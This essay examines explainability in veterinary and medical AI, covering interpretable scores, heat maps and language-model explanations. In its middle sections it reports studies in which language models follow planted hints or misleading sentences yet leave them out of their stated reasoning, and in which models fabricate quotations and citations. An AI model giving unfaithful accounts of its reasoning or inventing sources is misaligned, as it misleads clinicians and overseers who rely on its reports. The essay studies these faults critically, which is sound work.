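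Longer lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. If staff mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error. A secret model also makes it hard to adjust for facts it doesn't use. The kidney score has no line for dehydration, so a vet with a dehydrated cat knows she has to adjust for it herself. With a black box, she wouldn't know whether the model had already done so.

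### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. For tables of meaningful measurements, such as blood results, the evidence is mostly on her side. Caruana and colleagues reported these AUCs on patients held back from training:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
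| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

Random forests and boosted trees combine too many decision trees for anyone to follow. The additive model with pairs beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with boosted trees on readmission, which had 3,956 inputs. Logistic regression did clearly worse on readmission, so the simplest readable model isn't always good enough.

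Newer work has reached similar conclusions. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) reports that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tables of data, particularly small ones, and that boosted trees generally beat deep networks on tables. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) describes a neural network with a readable curve for each input, which performed comparably to black boxes across eight tables. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, ranked highest at predicting a quantity. The kidney model predicts whether a cat has a disease, which is a different kind of task, so that ranking may not apply to it. In the same study, the methods that optimized most heavily for small models also took much longer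 to train.

Sometimes a single measurement is hard to beat. *Mass spectrometry‐based urinary proteomic analysis in feline chronic kidney disease* trained a random forest on proteins in cats' urine. Its AUC on the training cats was 0.969, which was close to that of blood creatinine alone. (Vets use creatinine to diagnose the disease, which gives it an advantage.)

Rudin suggests a reason for results like these. Many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and the larger this group of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. Researchers call the group the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

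Images and free text are harder for simple models. A points score could give a point for the word "vomiting" in the notes, but it would give the same point for "no vomiting since Tuesday". And no score can usefully assign points to 50,176 pixels. Grote (2023) notes in *The Allure of Simplicity* that the first studies in which models matched medical experts at reading images all used deep learning. He doubts that a regression or a decision tree could replace such a model.

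For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes. To identify a sparrow, it compares the head, throat and feathers with its prototypes and adds up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. For the coughing dog, the software could show the edge of his heart beside a similar edge from an earlier dog with cardiomegaly.

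The similarities are part of the calculation, but the network also learned how to measure similarity, and the vet can't read that part. Two patches might count as alike because of the heart's shape or because the same machine took both films.

Grote calls the interpretability of simple scores and trees "strong" and that of hybrids of this kind "moderate". He discusses a hybrid for human mammograms whose AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91. Nobody had compared it with an unrestricted network, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost by making it readable. He also asks whether it matters if a highlighting step is inside the last layers of a network or on top of it. A design called BagNet is a clearer case. It scores small patches of an image separately and adds the scores, so a map of those scores accurately shows how each patch contributed to the result. It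 came close to the best networks on a standard set of photographs.

Grote nevertheless considers interpretable models the most promising approach for medicine. He objects that Rudin's case rests on evidence rather than principle, and that a new black-box model could overturn it for any particular task. Clinicians would then have to weigh accuracy against knowing how the model works. Grote would choose the model that people understand and that performs consistently in different settings, partly because some impressive scores come from fitting the benchmark too closely.

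Rudin can answer this criticism, because she proposes comparing the models task by task. Her stricter proposal would ban a black box from certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her milder one would require developers to report how well interpretable models did on the same task. This seems hard to object to, and it would produce the evidence that Grote says is missing.

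### Readable but still misleading

The asthma rule was easy to read but medically backwards. Reading a rule shows what the model does, but not why the rule should hold. The 2015 pneumonia model's predicted risk also jumped at age 86. Caruana and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because doctors treat people over 85 differently or because the model had fitted noise, and they warn against interpreting the curves as causal.

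*Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that additive models with similar accuracy can have visibly different curves. Rudin sees this as an advantage, because an expert can choose the version that makes the most sense. The chosen version makes the predictions, so its curves show what the model does even if the expert chose them for their plausibility. But the expert may reject a surprising curve that happens to be right.

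An input may not measure what its name suggests. In the pneumonia data, a value of zero for blood urea meant that nobody had measured it or that staff assumed it was normal. Zero lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look well. This is the same kind of shortcut as relying on the kidney test that clinics order only for suspected cases, but with a readable model the vet could at least see the curve and ask about it.

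A decision tree with hundreds of branches is also too large for anyone to hold in mind. The readmission model had 4,456 terms, of which Caruana and colleagues showed only the six largest for each of three patients. One patient had a 93% risk of readmission. That patient's top six terms, all of them drugs, added about 1.5 to the log-odds, which is less than a third of the nearly 4.9 needed to get from the average patient's risk to 93%.

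Rudin replies that a large model can still give short reasons. A kidney model might have hundreds of rules and recommend treatment if any one of them applies. The vet then needs to see only the rule that the cat met, such as "creatinine above 140 and dilute urine", because it fully accounts for the recommendation. But if the model doesn't recommend treatment, the reason is that none of the hundreds of rules applied. Rudin's example is a bank, which she assumes has to justify only refusals, whereas a vet also needs to understand why a model missed a disease.

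### Veterinary scores on new animals

Vets already use readable scores in emergency care, such as the APPLE (acute patient physiologic and laboratory evaluation) family. *Serum vitamin D concentrations in hospitalized critically ill dogs* lists the inputs to the short version for dogs as glucose, albumin, lactate, platelet count and a rating of mental alertness.

*Prognostic Significance of Organ Dysfunction in Cats With Polytrauma* tested existing scores on 38 badly injured cats whose data had not been used to build the scores. The animal trauma triage score predicted death with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.75 for the full APPLE score and 0.71 for the short one. A triage score above 5 correctly identified 11 of the 14 cats that died (78.6%) and wrongly flagged 5 of the 24 survivors (20.8%). With so few deaths, missing one more would have lowered the first percentage by seven points. The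 researchers also chose the cut-off using the same 38 cats, which tends to overstate its accuracy.

The APPLE score has had mixed results in dogs. In *Concentrations of Plasma Nucleosomes but Not Cell-Free DNA Are Prognostic in Dogs*, it was the best predictor of death among 49 injured dogs. But nine of the ten deaths were by euthanasia, so the score was partly predicting people's decisions. *Resting Cortisol Concentration as a Predictor of Illness Severity* found moderate evidence that the full APPLE score improved predictions for critically ill dogs, but no evidence that the short version did. The study included only 16 deaths, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

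Scores used in human medicine can perform very differently from place to place. *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models* reports that one pneumonia score's AUC ranged from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.88 across groups of patients. *Scoring Systems in Pyogenic Spondylodiscitis*, a review of scores for spinal infection, found that these scores often did worse on new patients than their developers had first reported.

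Many veterinary scores haven't been tested on animals from outside the places where they were developed. *Development and validation of a clinical risk score* presents a three-factor score for a disease that suddenly blinds dogs. A vet can calculate the score from routine blood tests, and 3 points or more may justify referral to an eye specialist. The researchers say the most important next step is to test the score on dogs from other places.

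## Reasons written by a language model

A language model can use the typed notes in a cat's record, which a points score mostly can't. Suppose the vet pastes the whole record into a language-model assistant and asks what is wrong with the cat. The reply is that the cat probably has chronic kidney disease, because her creatinine is high and her urine is too dilute for simple dehydration. This reads like a colleague's explanation and is much clearer than a bar chart. But the record also contains a letter from the cat's previous clinic with the words "probable kidney disease", and the reply doesn't mention the letter.

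### How the model produces its reasons

A language model calculates how likely each possible token, a word or part of a word, is to come next in a piece of text. The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* points out that predicting probable words is a different task from discovering or verifying the truth.

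A language model produces its reasons by the same process as its diagnosis. If the vet types "why?", the software adds her question to the conversation and the model generates a probable continuation. The software keeps no log of the calculations behind "kidney disease" for the model to report. In veterinary texts, a diagnosis of kidney disease usually comes with high creatinine and dilute urine, so the model is likely to give those reasons even if something else led to the diagnosis.

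An assistant may show the vet some reasoning, a justification or a citation:

| What the vet sees | Could it have affected the answer? | What she can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | Yes | Its facts, against the record and the animal, and its logic |
| Justification written after the answer | No | The same |
| Citation | Only if the model had the source's text before it answered | Whether the source exists, supports the claim and applies to this animal |

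Researchers call reasoning written before the answer a chain of thought. *Position* (2026) describes two steps, in which the model draws a chain c from the prompt p, and then an answer a from both:

c ~ P(c | p)

a ~ P(a | p, c)

The second line shows how the chain can affect the answer and still be incomplete. The prompt includes the previous clinic's letter, so the letter can make "kidney disease" more probable without being mentioned in the chain. A justification written after the answer can't have affected it.

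The companies behind the most capable models withhold the full text of the chain of thought, as Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) note in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. A vet who uses one of these models may see only the final response.

### Hints that go unmentioned

Researchers can test whether a chain of thought is faithful without looking inside the model. They ask a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

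*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They gave language models reasoning tasks with a bias built in, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, or worked examples in which the position of the correct answer followed a pattern. The bias shifted the models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention it.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested two reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice exam questions. According to Young, when a hint had influenced the answer, the chain mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length and detail don't show a vet that an explanation is complete.

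Young repeated the test on 12 models whose learned parameters are public, using 498 questions. The share of chains that mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. These rates also depend on the kind of hint and on how mentions are counted. On a set of logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1's chains mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 chains gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

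Medical questions give similar results. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT gave the hinted answer 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 92% to about 27%. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint in 51% of cases, but the other two models' explanations almost never did.

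A line labelled "hint" is close to an instruction, so it isn't surprising that models trained to follow instructions followed it. That doesn't explain why they didn't mention it in their reasons. The pattern of answer positions, by contrast, had almost no effect on these newer models.

Linzmayer and Elhadad's experiment is closer to the letter in the cat's record. They added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave an invented clinical claim in favour of a wrong answer or simply asserted that the wrong answer was correct. They tested a small version of DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, and GPT-5.4, which was a leading commercial model but is no longer OpenAI's newest. For 1,153 of the questions, they checked whether the models mentioned the added sentence.

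| | DeepSeek-R1 (small) | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the wrong answer after an invented claim | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Gave the wrong answer after a bare assertion | 73% | 62% | 49% |
| Final response mentioned the invented claim | 90% | 46% | 48% |
| Final response mentioned the bare assertion | 27% | 7% | 13% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the invented claim, and the responses mentioned it less often. When GPT-5.4's response didn't mention the assertion, 61% of the time it had given the wrong answer that the assertion pointed to. (The mention rates include cases in which the model resisted the sentence, so they aren't comparable with the 25% and 39% from 2025.)

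GPT-5.4 was 71 points more likely to give the wrong answer when an assertion came from an authority, but only 4 points more likely when the same assertion came from the patient. If this carries over to animals, "probable kidney disease" in a clinic's letter will influence the assistant much more than an owner's guess. Linzmayer and Elhadad point out that a wrong diagnosis can look like confirmed history after clinicians have copied it from note to note.

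The chains of thought were much more informative than the responses. In the two open models, they mentioned the misleading sentence in 81% to 98% of cases. The researchers also had another language model look for answers that the sentence had corrupted. When it could read an open model's chain of thought and was told what to look for, it caught 78% of them, with 5% false alarms. It caught at most 32% from the final responses alone. A maker that keeps the full chains could therefore screen its assistant's answers for this problem much better than a vet can.

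### Does the reasoning affect the answer?

A chain of thought can also be unfaithful because it plays no part in producing the answer. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model to quote the passage of the question behind each step of its reasoning. They then blanked out one passage at a time and reran the question. The answer changed for only about 10% of the steps, which they think probably means the models made up the reasons after the fact.

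Another explanation is that sick patients usually have several findings that point to the same diagnosis. If a model diagnoses kidney disease from high creatinine, dilute urine and small kidneys, any two may be enough, in which case blanking out the third won't change the answer even though the model used it. The researchers acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such combinations. They also found that blanking out a passage corrected ChatGPT's wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled its right ones, but this is weak evidence because ChatGPT had answered only eight questions wrongly.

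Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, edited the clinical details in exam questions. In one question, they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", but the model still discussed the acute form in its reasoning and gave the same answer. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, the model kept its answer and didn't mention the edit in its reasoning in 72.9% of cases.

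The 72.9% figure doesn't support the paper's description of such reasoning as decorative. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so the models were mostly right not to change it. If a model ignores a detail, a chain that leaves it out is an accurate report. In the mountain sickness example, the chain may well describe the model's mistake correctly, since both the reasoning and the answer fit the acute form. The figure mainly shows that these models often overlook clinical details, which is a serious but separate fault.

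The other tests by Xu and colleagues are more convincing. Accuracy stayed about the same when they damaged the reasoning text or asked for an answer without reasoning, so the written reasoning seems to have contributed little to these answers. But the models they could examine had only 7 to 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the big commercial models, and many exam questions may require recall more than reasoning.

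Linzmayer and Elhadad found a case in which the reasoning did affect the answer. They took 40 chains of reasoning in which the small DeepSeek model had reached the wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each chain off at various points and pasted the first part under the same question, with the misleading sentence removed. The model often still gave the wrong answer, so the pasted reasoning must have carried the sentence's influence. The chance of a wrong answer typically reached 50% about a third of the way through the chain with invented claims, and about 72% of the way through with bare assertions.

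A chain of thought can therefore be biased by something that doesn't appear in it. If this happens with the cat's record, the previous clinic's letter could bias the reasoning from early on, and each sentence would still sound like ordinary clinical argument.

### Unfaithful reasons can be good arguments

If the letter really did lead to the diagnosis, the reply is unfaithful, but the cat's creatinine is still high and her urine is still dilute. These are good reasons to suspect kidney disease, and the vet can check them against the lab report and the cat. Nobody rejects a valid proof because the mathematician guessed the result first, and human experts also often find their reasons after reaching a conclusion.

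A strong defence of written reasons is that they make claims about the animal, which a vet can judge without knowing anything about the model. "The urine is too dilute for simple dehydration", for example, is a claim about kidneys. A bar of 32.5 points for creatinine describes only the model, so it is useless if it describes the model wrongly.

But a one-sided argument can consist entirely of true statements, so checking each sentence isn't enough. Suppose the notes also say that the cat is losing weight despite eating well. In an old cat, this suggests an overactive thyroid. A model biased towards diagnosing kidney disease could leave out the weight loss, and the vet would find nothing wrong with the reasons it gave. She has to read the record herself, or at least ask the assistant for the strongest argument against its diagnosis.

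She can also run a simple version of the hint test. *Position* describes how researchers change the factors that a chain of thought presents as decisive and see whether the answer changes. The vet could start a new conversation, paste in the record without the letter, and ask again. It's best to repeat this several times, because the same question can produce different answers. If kidney disease drops down the list whenever the letter is missing, the letter influenced the answer. This only works for influences she thinks to test.

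### A dose for the cat

Some claims are much easier to settle. Suppose the cat weighs 4 kg and the vet asks the assistant for the dose of a painkiller (the drug and its doses are invented). The assistant recommends 2 mg per kilogram once a day, which is 8 mg, and gives the reason that cats absorb the drug poorly. It cites the manufacturer's data sheet.

The vet opens the data sheet, which gives 2 mg per kilogram for dogs and 0.5 mg per kilogram for cats. The correct dose for a 4 kg cat is 2 mg, and the assistant recommended four times that. The model may have confused the two species, or the record may have contained an old prescription for the owner's dog. The vet can correct the dose from the data sheet without knowing which.

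Suppose the assistant had recommended 0.5 mg per kilogram for the same wrong reason. The data sheet would have confirmed the dose, and the vet could have ignored the sentence about absorption. But she would still need to read the rest of the sheet, because it might say not to give the drug to cats with kidney disease. In that case, this cat probably shouldn't have it at any dose, and the assistant could have omitted that warning without writing anything false about the dose.

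In an opinion piece for vets, Trewarman (2026), who works in small-animal practice, warns that as models become more complex, vets will be less able to tell a hallucination (an invented statement) from an insight. He adds that "VetGPT told me to" is unlikely to satisfy an owner who asks why. A vet can give a better answer when the dose is on a data sheet, but she has less to go on when a drug has no approved dose for cats. The model's citation might then lead to a study of a few animals, which she would have to weigh up like any other weak evidence.

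### Checking a citation

A citation helps only if the source exists. Language models can write references from memory, as they do other text, so a reference can have a plausible title, journal and year even when no such paper exists. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, a study in human dermatology, distinguishes inaccurate references, where the publication is real but some details are wrong, from hallucinated ones, where the researchers couldn't find any such publication. A vet can sort out an inaccurate reference with a few minutes of searching, but a hallucinated one leaves the claim with no support. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* also tests references written from memory, and two reviewers checked each of its 300 references.

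Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, argue that simply counting hallucinations can mislead, because acting on an invented citation is different from acting on an invented treatment protocol. A model that hallucinates less often could therefore be more dangerous than one that hallucinates more.

Many assistants search for sources first and give the text to the model, which makes invented references much rarer. In *VetScore*, Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with 67 questions based on real queries to a veterinary question-answering system. The researchers, two of whom work for the company that runs the system, gave six models up to ten articles per question and told them to quote a passage to support every claim.

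The models rarely cited a source they hadn't been given, with a rate of 2.1% for the worst model. Their quotations were less reliable. Gemini 3.1 Pro's quotations matched the cited lines word for word 93% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.4 and 42% for Mistral Small 4. Most of the mismatches were harmless format changes or fair paraphrases, but more than 14% of Mistral's quotations were at least partly fabricated. A vet can catch fabrications by searching the article for the quoted words.

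She also has to check that a real quotation supports the claim next to it. The answers had about 31 quotations each on average, so at a minute per quotation this would take half an hour. Kartáč and colleagues built a program, VetScore, to do it automatically. It splits an answer into separate claims and uses a language model to judge whether the quotations support each one. It also rates how much harm the claim could do if it were wrong, from 1 (none) to 5 (direct harm to the patient). The score for an answer is

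1 − Σ w^2.426 (1 − v) / Σ w^2.426

where w is the harm rating and v is 1 for a supported claim and 0 for an unsupported one. Suppose an answer contains an unsupported dose rated 5 and two supported background claims rated 2. Two-thirds of its claims have support, but its score is only 0.18, because the dose carries about 82% of the weight.

This is a sensible way to decide what to check first, although the judgments behind it are uncertain. Veterinary professionals and students rated the same claims, and their agreement was only 0.62 on whether a quotation supported a claim and 0.46 on harm, where 1 is full agreement. The best models' judgments of support correlated with theirs at 0.78. VetScore also gives a short written reason for each judgment, but Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge that these reasons may not be faithful either.

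### How assistants do on veterinary questions

*Can ChatGPT diagnose my collapsing dog?*, an early test from 2023, found that ChatGPT's replies sounded reasonably logical but were wrong in quite a few cases. Models have improved a lot since then. Eryol cites a newer comparison on 15 invented cases in animal reproduction, in which a panel of experts rated answers from two language models, two specialists and two novice vets without knowing who had written them. Eryol takes the comparison as evidence that language models can be competent in specific scenarios, but it doesn't show how real patients would have fared.

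*PetQA* (Kim, Ham and colleagues, 2026), the largest test here, collected pet owners' real questions about dogs and cats from a South Korean website, along with vets' answers, and tested 18 models on 4,000 of the questions. On questions without pictures, GPT-4.1 had the highest factuality score, 0.569 out of 1, but its helpfulness score was 4.88 out of 5. Other language models did the scoring.

The gap between the two scores is consistent with the worry that fluent answers seem better than they are. But the factuality score measures agreement with a single vet's answer, so a model may lose points for a true statement that the vet left out. An expert who reviewed 100 of the vets' answers found only 85 correct. All 18 models are also older than the best ones now available.

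On the questions without pictures, giving the models passages from a standard veterinary reference improved factuality for 12 of the 18, but the best score rose only to 0.571. In one case, an irrelevant passage led a model to a wrong diagnosis, and the answer did not use the owner's photograph.

About five times as many of those questions concerned dogs as cats, so the average scores mostly reflect advice about dogs. Few figures seem to exist on how often assistants give advice meant for dogs to a vet treating a cat. The gap is serious because that error quadrupled the dose in the example above.

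Assistants do better at finding things in a record. In *Classification performance and reproducibility of GPT-4 omni for information extraction*, GPT-4o looked for six signs of chronic bowel disease in the records of 250 cats. Compared with the majority view of five people, it found 96.9% of the signs that were present and correctly ruled out 97.6% of those that were absent. But about one in five of the signs it reported was absent according to the majority, mostly in records where people also disagreed. If an assistant's reason is "the notes mention vomiting in March", the vet can check the March entry.

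Makers of veterinary assistants promise to make such checks easier. *Perceptions of ChatGPT- and veterinarian-generated responses to pet owners’ medical questions* mentions VetClinPathGPT, a tutor for students that takes its information only from authorised textbooks and a clinical pathology website. This narrows down where a vet has to look, but a model can still misreport the right source, as the fabricated quotations show.

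In January 2026, the company OpenVet published a safety charter for veterinary AI. Its press release (OpenVet, 2026) lists requirements for high-risk outputs such as doses, including evidence that vets can trace, dose limits for each species, and refusal when necessary information is missing. OpenVet also wants safety-critical calculations done by fixed rules rather than a language model's predictions. These requirements would address the problems in the dose example very well, but the release reports no tests of whether any product meets them. A vet with access to such a product could test a few herself, for example by leaving out the cat's weight when asking for a dose, or by asking for a dog's dose and then changing only the species.

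## How explanations change clinicians' decisions

A useful explanation, whether it is a bar chart, a heat map or a paragraph of reasons, would make a vet more likely to follow right advice and less likely to follow wrong advice. An explanation can easily do the first without the second. A red patch over the coughing dog's heart on a heat map might persuade a vet to accept a correct diagnosis she would otherwise have dismissed, but it might persuade her just as well when the diagnosis is wrong.

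### Why average accuracy isn't enough

Suppose software checks chest X-rays of coughing dogs for enlarged hearts. Heat maps make vets follow its advice more often, whether that advice is right or wrong.

| | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice followed | 40% | 70% |
| Vets' accuracy if the software is right 90% of the time | 78% | 84% |
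| Vets' accuracy if the software is right 60% of the time | 72% | 66% |

The answer is yes or no, so a vet who rejects wrong advice gets the dog right. Her accuracy is therefore

af + (1 − a)(1 − g)

where a is the software's accuracy, f is the share of right advice she follows and g is the share of wrong advice she follows. In a trial where the software is right 90% of the time, the heat maps raise accuracy by six points, even though vets now catch 30% of its errors instead of 60%. In a clinic whose patients are harder for the software, the same heat maps lower accuracy by six points. The break-even point is the increase in g divided by the increases in f and g together, which here is 30/40, or 75%.

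If the software in a study is never wrong, anything that persuades clinicians to follow its advice will improve their accuracy, even a line saying that the software is excellent. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the advice was correct, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

Asking clinicians how much they trust the software doesn't reliably show whether explanations improve their decisions. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that gave no insight into the advice earned about as much trust as real ones. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) mentions clinicians who say they are sceptical of a model's advice but rely on it anyway. Of the seven imaging studies in *How Explainable Artificial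 Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI*, four found that explanations were associated with more trust, which is useful only if the extra trust went to correct advice. A review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, describes two studies in which explanations appropriately lowered trust because they accompanied wrong advice.

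How often clinicians use the advice is an equally ambiguous measure, because more use is an improvement only when the recommendations are right. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* predicted that radiologists would use recommendations about lung nodules more often if they could see the reasoning.

Even f and g count a vet as having followed the software when she would have reached the same diagnosis alone. It's better to ask for her diagnosis both before and after she sees the advice. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* did this with family doctors, using ten skin lesions and both accurate and inaccurate advice. Comparing the two answers lets researchers calculate how often people switch when they were wrong and the advice was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the advice was wrong.

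Many papers on explainable AI in healthcare include no evaluation with users. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, excluded 84 of the 274 papers in their final round of screening for this reason.

### Models built to be wrong

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) report the most direct test of whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed descriptions, test results and chest radiographs of patients with acute respiratory failure, and estimated how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

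Participants first diagnosed two patients without a model, and their accuracy was 73.0%. They then diagnosed six patients with predictions available, three from a standard model and three from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to get heat maps as well and 231 to get only the predictions. The table shows the change in accuracy from 73.0%, in percentage points.

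| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that its explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. Another model predicted heart failure in overweight people, and Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) reports that the explanation highlighted body fat. These explanations, shown as heat maps, did point to the fault, but clinicians still did nine points worse than they had with no model.

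When an explanation highlights fat on a chest X-ray, clinicians will recognise it as a warning only if they know that the model might be using the patient's weight. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, 66.7% of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased by patient demographics. Fat and bone also appear on every chest X-ray, so highlighting there is easier to overlook than highlighting on a side marker.

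The heat maps recovered 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so their true effect could range from slight extra harm to recovering more than half the loss. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is firmer than these data support. But even if the heat maps recovered 7.2 points, clinicians would have done better without the biased model.

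The figures also give a rough estimate of how many of a tool's predictions can be biased before the losses outweigh the gains, assuming the clinician can't tell which ones are biased. Without heat maps, the limit is 2.9/(2.9 + 11.3), or about 20%. With heat maps, it is about 33%. These limits are very approximate because the confidence intervals are wide, but they suggest that the heat maps helped mostly by adding to the benefit of good predictions.

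### Heat maps that improved accuracy

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports the result most favourable to heat maps. The researchers gave 113 American radiologists 50 chest films each, seven of which showed at least one lung lesion. Every film came with a score from 0 to 100, and they told the radiologists that a score below 90 meant the software suspected a lesion. A randomly chosen group also saw heat maps.

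| | Score only | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Films with lesions detected | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right advice followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of a radiologist's accuracy on films with lesions and her accuracy on films without them. Accuracy on films with lesions was the same in both groups, so the whole gain came from films without them. This implies that radiologists wrongly reported a lesion on about 32% of clear films when they had no heat maps and about 23% when they did. Fewer false positives would spare some healthy patients a CT scan, but radiologists wouldn't find any more disease.

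The bottom row shows that radiologists with heat maps overruled fewer of the software's errors than those without them. Senoner and colleagues nevertheless say in their discussion that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, which was true only in a second experiment, in a factory. Hatherley and colleagues repeat the claim in their defence of post hoc explanations.

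The radiologists' figure for wrong advice is also uncertain, because the software's own scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 films, with two missed lesions and three false alarms. A drop of 6.9 points is therefore about a third of a film per radiologist. By the break-even formula, the heat maps would help if the software was right more than about 42% of the time, and it was right on 90% of these films. A clinic using that software on similar patients would probably be better off with the heat maps. The study had no group that read the films without software, so it can't show whether radiologists did better with either version than they would have alone.

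In the factory experiment, 48 Siemens workers checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Heat maps raised their balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the share of the software's errors they overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. Every worker had a picture of a faultless board for comparison, and the heat map marked where the new board seemed to differ. A worker could look at the marked spot and see whether a component was missing.

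Heat maps may do the opposite in mammography. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with a model's advice, and finally with both the advice and Grad-CAM maps. According to the article, a model can mislead radiologists and make the error more persuasive. With only six readers, the result could depend heavily on who they were.

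### A box or a typical film

Explanations also differ in how strongly they persuade. Kraft and colleagues discuss an experiment that compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest radiographs. In it, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each diagnosed eight patients, receiving correct advice for six and wrong advice for two. One group saw a box around the part of the radiograph that had supposedly led to the advice. The other saw the radiograph next to a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, much like the prototypes that Rudin proposes.

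When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes diagnosed 92.8% of cases correctly, compared with 85.3% for those shown typical examples. When it was wrong, the figures were 23.6% and 26.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians shown boxes also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. The two groups' ratings of the advice's usefulness didn't differ significantly, so asking physicians how useful they found it would not have revealed the effect.

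The experiment had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the boxes were better than no explanation or only better than the examples. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the examples by hand to imitate a very good system. A real model's heat maps are messier, as the comparisons with outlined disease showed, and might persuade physicians less.

### Explanations in longer clinical work

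Kraft and colleagues studied a task that takes hours, unlike a radiologist's ten-second reading of a film. They tested eight professionals who score arousals, which are brief disruptions of sleep, in overnight recordings of brain waves, breathing and other signals. Each scored about twelve hours of data in total. They worked without software, with a black box that only marked likely arousals, and with a transparent version that also showed the model's confidence at each moment, its cut-off, attributions for single arousals and a chart of the most important signals overall.

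Scorers did significantly better with software than alone. When they used it to check finished scoring, the transparent version improved their detection of individual arousals by a median of about 30% over the black box. It also took more time. Seven of the eight scorers said they would adopt the system with minor changes or none.

These results have two weaknesses besides the small number of people. The main comparison measured scorers against the clinical standard used to train the model, so anyone who moved towards the model's answers was likely to do better. The transparent version also changed several things at once, so the confidence display or the visible cut-off, rather than the attributions, could have produced the whole improvement.

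There is some reason to doubt the attributions. The chart of important signals ranked abdominal breathing movements, pulse and chest movements highest, although professional guidelines require an arousal to be visible in the brain waves. The model may really rely on breathing and pulse, which often change when a sleeper stirs. Or the attribution method may be inaccurate, since Kraft and colleagues used random noise as the baseline and accept that this can distort the results for some signals. The scorers' liking for transparency doesn't show which explanation is correct.

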